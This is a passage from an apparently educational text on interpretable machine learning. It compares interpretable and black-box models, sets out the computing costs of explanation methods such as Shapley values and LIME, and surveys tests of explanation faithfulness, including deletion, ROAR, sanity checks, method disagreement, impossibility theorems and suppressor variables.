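In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) tested models on two public-policy problems. The first was to predict which students would fail, using 1,044 Portuguese student records. The second was to predict which of about 21,600 houses near Seattle would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors would know where to look first. Tutors and assessors could reach only a quarter of cases, so Bell and colleagues measured overall accuracy and also precision in the top 25% (the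 share of the model's highest-ranked quarter that were real positives).

| Problem and measure | Best black box | Best interpretable model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, accuracy | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 |
| Students, precision in top 25% | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.00 |
| Houses, accuracy | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 |
| Houses, precision in top 25% | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.07 |

The black boxes are hardly more accurate overall, but with the best one, XGBoost, seven more of every 100 houses that assessors visit would be the right ones. XGBoost adds up many decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The two other black boxes had a precision of 0.77 and 0.78, no better than a single decision tree, so an opaque model does not guarantee higher precision.

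Bell and colleagues did not try additive models, which might have narrowed the gap. Two features in the student data included information from the year the models were predicting. This made the task easier for every model and may have hidden a difference between them.

They also asked 168 people per problem to predict the models' outputs, and found no significant difference overall between the black boxes and the interpretable models. A bank that gives up accuracy for a decision tree should therefore check that its staff understand the tree.

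A larger benchmark, *TabArena* (2025), gives black boxes a clearer lead. It ranks models on 51 tabular datasets with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, and also reports how much lower the best method's error is on average. These are its results for individually tuned models:

| Model | Elo | How much lower the best method's error is |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (black box, boosted trees) | 1450 | 9.0% |
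| Explainable boosting machine | 1236 | 15.0% |
| Linear model | 882 | 31.4% |

A lead of 214 Elo points means that LightGBM should beat the explainable boosting machine on about 77% of datasets, but Elo ratings don't reflect the size of each win. The last column suggests that LightGBM's error is very roughly 7% lower, so where the explainable boosting machine has an error of 10%, LightGBM might have 9.3%. "No strict trade-off" and "the black box usually wins" can both be fair descriptions of a difference that small. The linear model is much further behind, so a study that uses linear models to represent all interpretable models will exaggerate the accuracy lost by choosing an interpretable one.

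Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, confirm that the choice of interpretable model matters. They compared 16 such models on 216 datasets, without any black boxes. Explainable boosting machines ranked first at predicting numbers, and linear models were among the worst. For sorting cases into two classes, explainable boosting machines had a slight advantage and naive Bayes, a probabilistic method, did badly, but the other methods were hard to separate. Measurable properties of a dataset, such as how close its patterns are to linear, reliably indicated which of two methods would predict numbers better, but not which would classify better, so an analyst has to try several methods for classification.

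Dataset size also seems to matter. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2026), a systematic review, found that neural networks tended to do better with more data and more features, while additive models stayed competitive on smaller datasets. Many of the studies it covered described their data or networks incompletely.

Black-box models for tables have since improved. The strongest are now tabular foundation models, neural networks that are trained in advance on many tables and can then make predictions for a new one without further training. One of these models, Kumo-Tabular, wins about 95% of its comparisons on the TabArena leaderboard reproduced in *TabAbax* (2026), which covers 99 methods. The gap measured in 2025 therefore probably understates what a bank would give up today by choosing an additive model.

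*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) replaces the opaque last step of a tabular foundation model with a weighted average of known outcomes, so that a loan officer, for example, could see which past customers determined a prediction. Users can concentrate the weight on fewer customers, which makes the prediction easier to inspect but may make it less accurate. The weights still depend on a neural network's measure of how similar customers are.

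### Where interpretability does cost accuracy

Additive models fail when features matter mainly in combination. Suppose that either of two drugs cures a patient, but the two cancel out when taken together. An additive model that scores each drug as helpful must score the combination as even better, which is wrong. Adding a term for the pair fixes this case, but 20 features form 190 possible pairs, and some effects involve three or more features. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), additive models lose performance on data dominated by such high-order interactions.

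Images are harder still because a single pixel has no fixed meaning, so a curve for one pixel would be useless to a doctor. Rudin acknowledges deep learning's large advantage on images and proposes building interpretability into the network. In a prototype network, which Rudin helped to develop, the final layers compare parts of a new photograph with parts of training photographs, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. The network then predicts the species from a weighted sum of these similarities. Rudin reports that such networks are roughly as accurate as the ones they were built from, though harder to train. People can see which parts the network matched, but the measure of similarity is itself learned.

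Concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, make predictions from named concepts. In a model that identifies birds, one part estimates concepts such as wing colour and beak shape from a photograph, and a second part predicts the species from those estimates alone. If the model mistakes a brown wing for a black one, a birdwatcher can correct the concept and see whether the prediction changes.

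The design can reduce accuracy. If two species differ only in leg colour and leg colour is not on the list, the second part cannot tell them apart, whereas an ordinary network could use anything in the image. A longer list reduces the problem, but people usually have to label the training images for every concept. The step from pixels to concepts also remains a black box.

For text, OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) tries to make the network itself easier to follow. The researchers trained transformers, the networks behind language models, in which almost all weights are zero. Weights set the strength of the connections between a network's units, so each unit in these transformers connects to only a few others. The researchers then searched for circuits, the smallest parts of the network that could still do a given simple task.

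The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models that predicted text about equally well. Disabling only the circuit for a task severely damaged performance on that task, which is good evidence that the model used it. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that many of the remaining weights can be explained one at a time, far more than in dense models.

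The OpenAI researchers report that, at a given size, a model with more weights set to zero is less capable. Larger models ease this trade-off, but the researchers had not managed to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Leading language models are much larger, so nobody can yet replace one with a sparse model that people can understand.

### The computing cost of explanations

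Exact Shapley values require the model's average output for every subset of the features, and *n* features make 2ⁿ subsets. The table assumes 100 reference patients and a model that takes one millisecond per run:

| Features | Subsets | Time to explain one patient |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1.7 minutes |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 29 hours |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 3.4 years |

Sampling avoids most of this work. The program picks a random reference patient and a random order of the features, switches the features to the new patient's values in that order, one at a time, and records each change in the output. With 30 features, this takes 31 runs. Repeating it a thousand times takes 31,000 runs, or 31 seconds. The average change for each feature estimates its Shapley value.

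The estimate's random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of orders, so halving the error takes four times as many runs. Two features with similar scores may swap ranks when someone repeats the calculation.

Models made of decision trees allow a better shortcut, called TreeSHAP. A patient's path through a tree depends only on the few features tested along the way, so TreeSHAP can calculate how all the subsets distribute over the tree's endpoints, or leaves, without listing them. The work grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth. For 500 trees with 64 leaves each and a depth of six, that is about 1.2 million basic steps, compared with 34 trillion for going through every subset of 30 features. The result has no sampling error, but one common version takes its averages from the training data recorded in the trees instead of a separate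 reference population, which can change the values.

Computing Shapley values for a purely additive model doesn't require evaluating subsets of features, because the order in which features are added doesn't matter, as with the linear hospital score. A feature's Shapley value is the height of its curve for this patient minus the curve's average height over the reference population.

LIME's computing time doesn't double with each added feature, but Saeed and Omlin point out that it has to fit a new model for every case. If it uses 5,000 altered copies of each case, a bank that explains a million decisions has to run its black-box model five billion times.

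Interpretable models incur their computing cost during training. The three-rule model that matched COMPAS came from a program that minimises

$$\text{share of training cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

With λ = 0.01, the program adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Finding the best possible list is hard in general, although Rudin reports that it took under a minute on the Florida data. Billa and colleagues found that a similar method for finding small, optimal decision trees took about 100 times as long to train as the standard method and predicted no better. But its trees were smaller, and a bank has to train only once per model, not once per customer.

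### Choosing a model

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with simple models and moving to more complex ones gradually, with additive models as an intermediate step. It cites work by Hand showing that simple models often achieve over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a standard collection of datasets. For a bank or hospital with tabular data, the procedure could be:

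1. Choose the measure that matches the use, before training anything. If assessors can visit only a quarter of houses, overall accuracy is the wrong measure.
2. Fit a linear model, a small decision tree and an additive model, and have someone who knows the subject check them. Correct any errors in the data that this brings to light.
3. Train a strong, current black box on the same corrected data.
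4. Compare the models on cases that none of them has seen, and check whether chance could explain the gap.
5. Convert the gap into patients, loans or houses, and let the people who will bear the consequences help decide whether it matters.

One way to do step 4 is to count the cases that only one model gets right. Suppose the hospital tests both models on 1,000 patients and finds 60 such cases, 35 where the black box is right and 25 where the additive model is. The black box is then more accurate by one percentage point. But if the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur about a quarter of the time, so the hospital needs more test cases before it gives up a model that its doctors can read.

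An explainable model can still be the better choice when it is clearly less accurate than a black box. Seven more correct visits per 100 may not justify a tax office using a system that homeowners cannot check, but finding seven more tumours per 100 patients would probably justify a clinic using a black box.

Customers who buy a finished model can't follow this procedure themselves, because they rarely have the training data. Rudin suggests two rules that would help them. The stricter one would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The weaker one would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. A hospital can ask its supplier for that figure even without such a law.

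## Testing whether an explanation matches the model

A hospital that keeps a black-box model depends on post-hoc explanations, which are hard to check by eye. Suppose a heat map highlights the wrong part of an X-ray. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, point out that the viewer cannot tell whether the model or the explanation is flawed. A map that highlights the tumour can also mislead, because a faulty explanation method may hide a faulty model. Yet of the 34 people Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed, 15 checked explanations against expert knowledge and only 12 used quantitative metrics.

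Automatic tests use an experiment instead of the viewer's judgement. The tester changes the input or the model and records whether the output or the explanation responds as it should.

### Deletion and insertion

The deletion AUC on the sample evaluation card comes from a deletion test, which removes features in the order in which the explanation ranks them. A small area is good. The tester removes a feature by replacing it with its baseline value. If each removal counts as one unit of width, the area is

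$$A = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{f(x^{(k-1)}) + f(x^{(k)})}{2}$$

Here *f* is the model and *x*⁽ᵏ⁾ is the input after *k* removals.

The model 3a + 2b + c outputs 6 at the input (1, 1, 1). One explanation ranks its features in the order a, b, c, and another ranks them in the order c, b, a.

| Baseline | Order of removal | Outputs | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | a, b, c | 6, 3, 1, 0 | 7 |
| (0, 0, 0) | c, b, a | 6, 5, 3, 0 | 11 |
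| (1, 0, 0) | a, b, c | 6, 6, 4, 3 | 14.5 |
| (1, 0, 0) | c, b, a | 6, 5, 3, 3 | 12.5 |

The first ranking does better with the all-zero baseline, as one would expect from the weights. With the baseline (1, 0, 0), the second does better, although the model and the input are the same. The first ranking starts by removing a, but the input already has a = 1, so this step replaces 1 with 1 and the output stays at 6.

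Both baselines are valid. As with the hospital score, each feature contributes weight × (value − baseline), which gives 3, 2 and 1 for the first baseline and 0, 2 and 1 for the second. The best order for the second baseline is b, c, a, with an area of 11.5. A tester who uses a different baseline from the explanation method is therefore measuring something different from what the method explains. With images, too, if the baseline is black, removing a black pixel changes nothing, so the test can't raise an explanation's score for highlighting a dark tumour.

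*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced the deletion score together with an insertion score. For insertion, the tester starts from the baseline and adds the features back, most important first, so a large area under the curve is good. For the model above and the all-zero baseline, adding a, b and c in turn gives outputs of 0, 3, 5 and 6, and an area of 11. Deleting c, b and a in turn gives the same curve in reverse, so insertion adds no information when the model is additive.

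Testing insertion as well as deletion does add information when features can substitute for each other, because a feature can be enough to produce an output even if the model doesn't need it. The earlier model that flags anyone who is over 55 or retired still flags a retired 60-year-old when either feature alone is deleted, which shows that it doesn't need both. Inserting either feature alone also raises the flag, which shows that each is sufficient.

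### Inputs the model has never seen

If a tester deletes a patient's blood pressure by setting it to zero, the model receives a value that no living patient has. This isn't a problem for a linear formula, but a neural network wasn't trained on such patients and may give almost any output. A drop in the score then doesn't show that blood pressure was important. Using the average blood pressure instead is a less extreme change, but it can still produce combinations of values that no real patient has.

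Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how much this matters in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their network correctly classified 76.68% of photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a new network trained on similarly damaged photographs reached 63.53%. The damaged photographs still contained most of the information, and the first network failed mainly because it had not been trained on such pictures.

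Their remedy is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the top-ranked 10% of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels.

A ranking is better if removing its top features lowers accuracy more. Hooker and colleagues first tried this test on artificial data with 16 features, of which only four were informative. They used the worst possible ranking, which put the useless features first. Accuracy still fell quickly when they didn't retrain the model, so the ranking looked good. When they did retrain it, accuracy held until 75% of the features were gone and only the informative ones were left.

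They then tested 18 methods on three image datasets and trained five networks for each setting, about 1,350 in all. Three basic methods did no better than removing pixels at random:

- gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel
- integrated gradients, which add up the gradients along a path from a baseline image to the real one
- guided backpropagation, a variant of gradients that discards negative signals on their way back through the network

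SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine maps of several noisy copies of the image, did far better than random. SmoothGrad, which averages such maps, did worse than a single map.

ROAR has its own problems, some of which Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. It tests a retrained network, not the one the explanation describes. If the tester deletes age from the hospital's records, the new model can learn from year of birth instead and lose no accuracy, even if the explanation correctly said that the old model used age. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) adds that the new network can use the positions of the missing pixels as a clue. For example, if a map removes exactly the pixels that make up a bird, the network can still recognise the bird from the shape of the hole.

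Redundancy may also explain a result in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021). On a set of small photographs, three methods, including integrated gradients, could remove up to 70% of the pixels before the retrained network lost any accuracy. Methods with smoother maps did better. The researchers suspected that the smoothness itself helped, and when they smoothed their own method's maps, its results matched the best.

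*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) shows that this is a general weakness. The study blurred saliency maps without using the model or the images, so the blurring could not add any information about the model. The blurred maps still scored better in 76 of 81 comparisons on ROAR, and in 78 of 81 on ROAD, a variant meant to be less prone to such distortions.

They also prove that a better score can go with a worse explanation. For example, a dataset might have two features, where the correct label always equals the first and the second is noise. A correct explanation identifies whichever feature a given model relies on, so it sometimes picks the second, and removing that feature doesn't lower accuracy after retraining. An explanation that always picks the first feature is useless for understanding the model, but it gets a perfect ROAR score because it describes the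 data.

Their comparison of two random controls shows how much the shape of the removed area matters. On a dataset of bird photographs, removing half of the pixels at scattered random positions left the retrained network with 71% accuracy, while removing one random rectangle of the same total area left it with 28%. A method whose maps consist of large blotches should therefore have to beat random blotches, because beating scattered pixels proves very little.

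*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) still recommends insertion and deletion or ROAR for evaluating the faithfulness of RISE heat maps on tissue images. A hospital that buys its model usually can't run ROAR, because the test requires the training data. Even if it could, the result would not show whether the explanation for one patient is right, because ROAR measures how well a method does on average.

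### Randomising the model

An explanation that describes what a model has learned should change when that learning is destroyed. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) bases two tests on this idea. The first replaces a network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compares the saliency maps before and after. The second shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a network until it has memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. That network does no better than chance on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

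Gradients passed, and so did GradCAM, which draws a coarse map from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation and its combination with GradCAM failed because their maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines without using a model. Such a map can look convincing because people expect the evidence for "bird" to be along the bird's outline.

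Integrated gradients and a simpler relative, gradient × input, gave a mixed result. Suppose three pixels have brightness 10, 1 and 0, and a model multiplies them by 3, 2 and 1. Gradient × input then gives the scores 30, 2 and 0. With the random weights −1, 4 and 2, the scores become −10, 4 and 0. Ignoring the signs leaves the ranking unchanged, because the first pixel's brightness outweighs the change in weights. Keeping the signs lowers the rank correlation from 1 to −0.5. Adebayo and colleagues found the same pattern in real networks, so a tester has to decide in advance whether signs count.

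Later work questioned how much failing a sanity check reveals about an explanation method. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the data. If an image contains one object on an empty background, even an untrained network's map has little else to highlight. The researchers therefore built images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to recognise the digit and another the shape. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object for each network, and its maps differed from those of a random network, so it passed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) notes that results also depend on how the tester draws the random weights.

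Passing the test means even less, since it shows only that the explanation depends on the weights in some way. A method that ranked the features from least to most important would pass easily, because its ranking would change whenever the weights changed.

### Small changes to the input

Two nearly identical patients should usually get nearly identical explanations. A common way to measure this stability is to look for the worst case among an input's neighbours:

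$$L(x) = \max_{x' \text{ near } x} \frac{\lVert e(x) - e(x') \rVert}{\lVert x - x' \rVert}$$

Here *e*(*x*) is the explanation for input *x*, and a small *L* means a stable explanation. In the hospital's linear model, age has a Shapley value of 0.20 for a 60-year-old and 0.22 for a 61-year-old with the same blood pressure, which gives a ratio of 0.02. If the estimate for the older patient were 0.05, the ratio would be 0.15. Nothing in the model could explain that ratio, so the error would have to come from the method.

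Stability is harder to judge for a black box, because the model itself may change abruptly. If risk is flat up to the age of 50 and then climbs steeply, the gradient at 49 should differ from the gradient at 51, so a stable explanation would be wrong there. A method can also be perfectly stable but uninformative, for example if it names age as the main reason for every patient. Dembinsky and colleagues describe versions of the stability test that reduce the problem of abrupt changes, for example by comparing only neighbours that get the same prediction, or by dividing by the change inside the model instead of the change in the input.

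They list repeatability separately. It matters for LIME and sampled Shapley values because both rely on random draws, so their results can differ between runs. Running the method twice on the same input and comparing the results is one of the easiest tests.

### When methods disagree

Testers often run several explanation methods and hope they agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

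From the interviews, Krishna and colleagues derived six measures of agreement. The simplest is the share of features that two explanations have in common among their top *k*:

$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|\,\text{top}_k(A) \cap \text{top}_k(B)\,|}{k}$$

The stricter measures also require the features to have the same rank or the same sign. Suppose two explanations of a loan decision give these top three features:

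| Rank | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | income (+) | income (+) |
| 2 | debt (−) | age (+) |
| 3 | age (+) | debt (+) |

Feature agreement is 1, because both name the same three features. Only income has the same rank in both, so rank agreement is 1/3. Income and age have matching signs, so sign agreement is 2/3. Signed rank agreement, which requires both rank and sign to match, is 1/3. The other two measures compare the order of a set of features that the user chooses. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of pairs in the same order, here 2/3, and the rank correlation is 0.5.

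Krishna and colleagues applied these measures to six methods, with models trained on tables, news articles and photographs. For a neural network trained on seven features from COMPAS records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for several defendants. The methods agreed more on which features were in the top five, but this is weak evidence of consistency because any two sets of five features out of seven share at least three, and random sets share 71% on average.

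Disagreement was worse for news articles, where most pairs of methods had a signed rank agreement below 0.1 on the top 11 words. For photographs, it depended on whether the methods scored whole regions or single pixels. The rank correlation was about 0.90 between LIME and a SHAP method on regions, but 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad on pixels.

To find out how people choose, the researchers showed 25 participants, about half of them from industry, pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose the SHAP method 66.7% of the time it was on offer and gradient × input only 7.0%. Their reasons were mostly unrelated to whether the explanation was right:

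- 33% cited the method's theory or how recently it was published
- 32% said that one explanation fitted their intuition better
- 23% said that LIME and SHAP are better suited to tables

Fourteen participants had encountered disagreements in their own work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, and five had no way to resolve the conflict. The other two suggested using a metric such as fidelity. The often-quoted finding that 86% lack a principled approach therefore refers to 12 of these 14 participants.

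Some disagreements between methods are not errors. LIME and SHAP, for example, answered different questions about the hospital patient. Of the 25 data scientists interviewed, 24 knew that the methods' scores are not directly comparable, but they still expected the rankings and signs to match.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains the model so that explanation methods agree more about it. Users then have fewer contradictions to resolve, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. The training also changes the model, so it doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing one.

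### What the impossibility theorems prove

Even opposite signs can both be correct, and a theorem about SHAP and integrated gradients explains why. Suppose a bank's model scores applicants by income, in thousands of dollars. An applicant earns 50 and the baseline is 20. Here are two models the bank might have:

| Income | Score from model A | Score from model B |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (baseline) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
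| 40 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 50 (applicant) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 60 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

SHAP gives income a value of 0.5 − 0.2 = +0.3 for both models. But a raise would help the applicant under model A and hurt them under model B. The gradient at 50 is positive for A and negative for B, so its sign is opposite to SHAP's for B. Both values are correct, but they measure different things, and only the gradient shows whether a raise would help the applicant.

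*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) generalises this to every method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get on its own. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, and their supporters often cite such properties as reasons to trust them.

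Now suppose someone uses only the scores to decide whether a model behaves in one way near an input, such as rising with income, or in another, such as falling. Sensitivity and specificity are the probabilities of a correct answer in the two cases, each for the least favourable model. The main theorem is

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

A coin toss achieves 0.5 + 0.5, and always giving the same answer achieves 1 + 0, so no rule based on the scores can guarantee better results than guessing. The proof works like the table. For any behaviour near the applicant and any score, one can construct a model that has both by adjusting what the model does further away.

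The theorem assumes that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood in question, which is nearly always true. It also assumes that the type of model is flexible enough to take such shapes, which is true of neural networks but not of linear models.

The theorem concerns the least favourable model, and real models may be easier to explain. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tables and three image collections. They trained ten networks on each, measured how the networks responded when features moved by up to 10% of their range, and then tried to predict those responses from the explanation scores. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables. Every method was close to guessing on the images, but those experiments tested single pixels, whereas people usually read heat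 maps by region.

The theorem doesn't make Shapley values false. They still correctly divide the gap between this applicant and the average. It rules out reading them as advice about what would happen if a feature changed, and it leaves several ways to answer that question:

- If the model is linear, the scores do reveal how it behaves.
- For very small changes, the gradient is reliable.
- For larger changes, one can run the model on many altered inputs and look at the results.

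Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs the last approach needs. They assume that the output never changes faster than the input, and ask whether a 5% change in the input can move the output by more than 1%. For a single feature, their formula gives a 1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 92% chance of detecting such an effect in five runs. For ten features together, about 20,000 runs detect it over 90% of the time with no false alarms, which takes 20 seconds at a millisecond per run. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so nobody can check every combination of pixels in an image this way.

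### Toolkits and the VXAI framework

Software packages now bundle many of these tests. Dembinsky and colleagues count 27 metrics in the 2023 paper on Quantus, in six categories that include faithfulness, robustness and randomisation. OpenXAI, a benchmark that Agarwal and colleagues released in 2022, concentrates on faithfulness and stability, with 11 metrics by the same count. Both packages deal with feature attributions. They save testers from writing their own code and make it easier to compare results between laboratories, but testers still have to choose the metrics and the baseline.

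VXAI, the framework that Dembinsky and colleagues propose, is an attempt to sort the whole field. They reviewed 1,459 articles, found 362 that introduced a metric or a variant of one, and merged these into 41 groups. They left out tests with human participants. Each group has a place on three scales. The first is the quality that it measures:

- parsimony: the explanation is short
- plausibility: it fits what people expect
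- coverage: the method can explain every case
- fidelity: the explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning (faithfulness, in the terms used here)
- continuity: similar cases get similar explanations
- consistency: repeated runs give the same explanation
- efficiency: the method is fast and widely applicable

The second scale is the type of explanation: feature attributions, concepts, examples (including counterfactuals), simple substitute models, or text. The third is how far the tester has to interfere, which determines who can run the test:

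| Level | What the tester does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | inspects the explanation and the input | counting the features it names |
| 2 | observes the model without changing anything | repeating the explanation |
| 3 | changes the input | deletion, insertion, stability |
| 4 | changes the model | random weights, ROAR |
| 5 | needs special data or a special model | scoring against a known right answer |

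A hospital with access only to a supplier's finished model can use the first three levels. According to Dembinsky and colleagues, these levels also assess a particular explanation in its actual setting, while the last two are mainly for comparing methods.

Faithfulness has the most metrics, with 18 of the 41 groups measuring it directly. Dembinsky and colleagues take this variety as a sign that there is no accepted way to measure it. They found that 25 of the groups apply to feature attributions, but found only two that had been used on text explanations.

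The framework makes it easier to find a test but doesn't show which tests work. Its creators did not test the metrics against each other, and they note that few metrics come with a threshold for a good score. They also warn about methods that optimise a metric while producing the explanation, as many counterfactual methods do. For these methods, a good score on that metric is not independent evidence that the explanation is good.

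### Which tests to run first

Dembinsky and colleagues put faithfulness first, then consistency and continuity, and only then brevity and plausibility, because a short and believable explanation is worthless if it is wrong. They recommend using several metrics and comparing the results with those of random explanations. In practice it makes sense to start with whatever is cheap and can rule an explanation out. For the hospital, the order could be:

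1. Write down the claim and the baseline. "Age put this patient's score 0.20 above our average" is testable, but "age mattered" isn't.
2. Run the method again with new random draws. If the top features change, use more samples or drop the method. Identical results don't show that the explanation is right, because a method can repeat the same mistake every time.
3. Test the claim on the model. Change the patient's age over a realistic range, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the score moves as the explanation implies. If it doesn't move, change related features such as retirement as well.
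4. Run deletion and insertion tests on many patients, with the explanation's own baseline and at least one other realistic one, and compare the results with random rankings. With three features, a random ranking is perfect one time in six, so a single patient proves little. These tests use only the order of the features, so a pass does not show that the scores have the right size or sign.
5. Make small changes to the input. If the explanation jumps, check whether the model's behaviour jumps too before blaming the method.
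6. Randomise the weights, if the supplier allows it. If the explanation stays the same, don't use the method to look for faults in the model.

ROAR is worth the computation mainly for researchers choosing a method to use on thousands of images. They should include blurred maps and random blotches as controls.

None of these tests measures what happened to the patients. An explanation could pass all of them while faithfully describing a model that has wrongly learned that asthma protects people from dying of pneumonia.

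## Testing explanations against a known right answer

A faithful explanation can mislead people even when the model has learned nothing false. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. Their simplified formula for the result is

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrate + 40 × diabetes + noise,

where carbohydrate is the amount eaten at breakfast and diabetes is 1 for patients with the disease and 0 for everyone else. Suppose the result is 125. A patient with diabetes who skipped breakfast would typically get that result (85 + 40), but so would a healthy patient who ate 100 units of carbohydrate (85 + 0.4 × 100). A good model therefore considers diabetes almost certain if the patient skipped breakfast, and very unlikely after the large meal.

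In this example, patients with and without diabetes eat the same breakfasts, and the model needs the breakfast data only to interpret the glucose reading. For the patient who ate the large meal, a feature attribution would correctly show that the carbohydrate counted against diabetes. A reader could easily, and wrongly, conclude that big breakfasts protect against the disease.

### Suppressor variables

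Statisticians call a feature like this breakfast a suppressor variable. It has no association with the target (what the model is meant to predict), but it improves predictions because the model can use it to remove noise from another feature. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. A model may still need age as an input, because normal blood pressure varies with age. Lighting can play the same role in photographs.

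Haufe and colleagues argue that explanation methods need what they call the statistical association property, which means giving significant importance only to features that are statistically associated with the target. This is a minimum requirement, because the features don't have to cause the target and a method that never gave any feature significant importance would pass.

They show how methods fail with an example small enough to calculate by hand. The target *y* is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and there are two features:

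$$x_1 = y + \text{noise}_1, \qquad x_2 = \text{noise}_2$$

The noise has a variance of 0.8 in feature 1 and 0.5 in feature 2, and the correlation between the two is 0.8. Guessing *y* from feature 2 alone gives the right answer half the time, while guessing from the sign of feature 1 alone gives it about 87% of the time.

Using both features is better, because feature 2 gives a rough estimate of the noise in feature 1. The best estimate is 0.8 × √(0.8/0.5) × *x*₂, or about 1.01 × *x*₂. Subtracting it from feature 1 reduces the noise variance from 0.8 to 0.29 and raises accuracy to about 97%. This is the best possible model for these data. If its weights are scaled so that their squares add up to 1, they are 0.70 for feature 1 and −0.71 for feature 2, so the feature unrelated to the target has the larger weight in magnitude.

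Which weight is larger depends partly on the units. A typical variation in feature 1 still changes the score more than a typical variation in feature 2 (0.94 against 0.50). But under the statistical association property, feature 2 should get no credit.

Haufe and colleagues list many popular methods that do give it credit: LIME, SHAP, gradients, integrated gradients, counterfactual explanations, partial dependence plots (which show the average output for each value of a feature) and permutation importance (the loss of accuracy from shuffling a feature's values). Most of the calculations come from *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023). For a linear model like this one, gradients and LIME essentially return the weights.

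A deletion test doesn't reveal the problem either. Setting feature 2 to zero lowers the accuracy from 97% to 87%, so an explanation that rates it as important looks faithful. Interpretable models have the same weakness, because anyone can read the weights 0.70 and −0.71 but can't tell from them that the model uses the second feature to cancel noise.

Some methods do give feature 2 exactly zero. One of them, Pattern, measures the covariance between each feature and the model's output, or how much the two vary together. Feature 2 has a covariance of 0.506 with feature 1 and a variance of 0.5, so its covariance with the output is

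0.703 × 0.506 − 0.711 × 0.5 = 0.

Cases with high and low values of feature 2 get the same average score, because the model has removed all the information feature 2 contains about the noise. Pattern can detect this because it uses the data as well as the model. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) proposes a version for nonlinear models.

But looking at features one at a time can miss those that are informative only in combination. Suppose two features are each 1 or −1 at random and the target is their product. Neither feature is associated with the target by itself, but together they determine it completely. Pattern would give both features zero, as a strict reading of the statistical association property would require. Martin and Haufe accept that measures of this kind are not enough.

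### What people want explanations for

Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 people, of whom 20 wanted explanations to help them understand patterns in data and 18 wanted them to help debug models. Haufe and colleagues argue that methods that assign importance to suppressors are unreliable for both purposes and for deciding what to change in the world.

When people look for faults in a model, they often check whether it uses the features an expert would expect. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) describes a disease that is equally common in men and women, and a blood marker whose normal level differs between the sexes. A good model uses sex to correct the marker. A clinician who sees a high importance score for sex might reject this model as biased, or wrongly conclude that the disease is more common in one sex.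 Similarly, if a hiring model puts weight on race, the size of the score doesn't show whether the model is discriminating or removing differences related to race from another feature.

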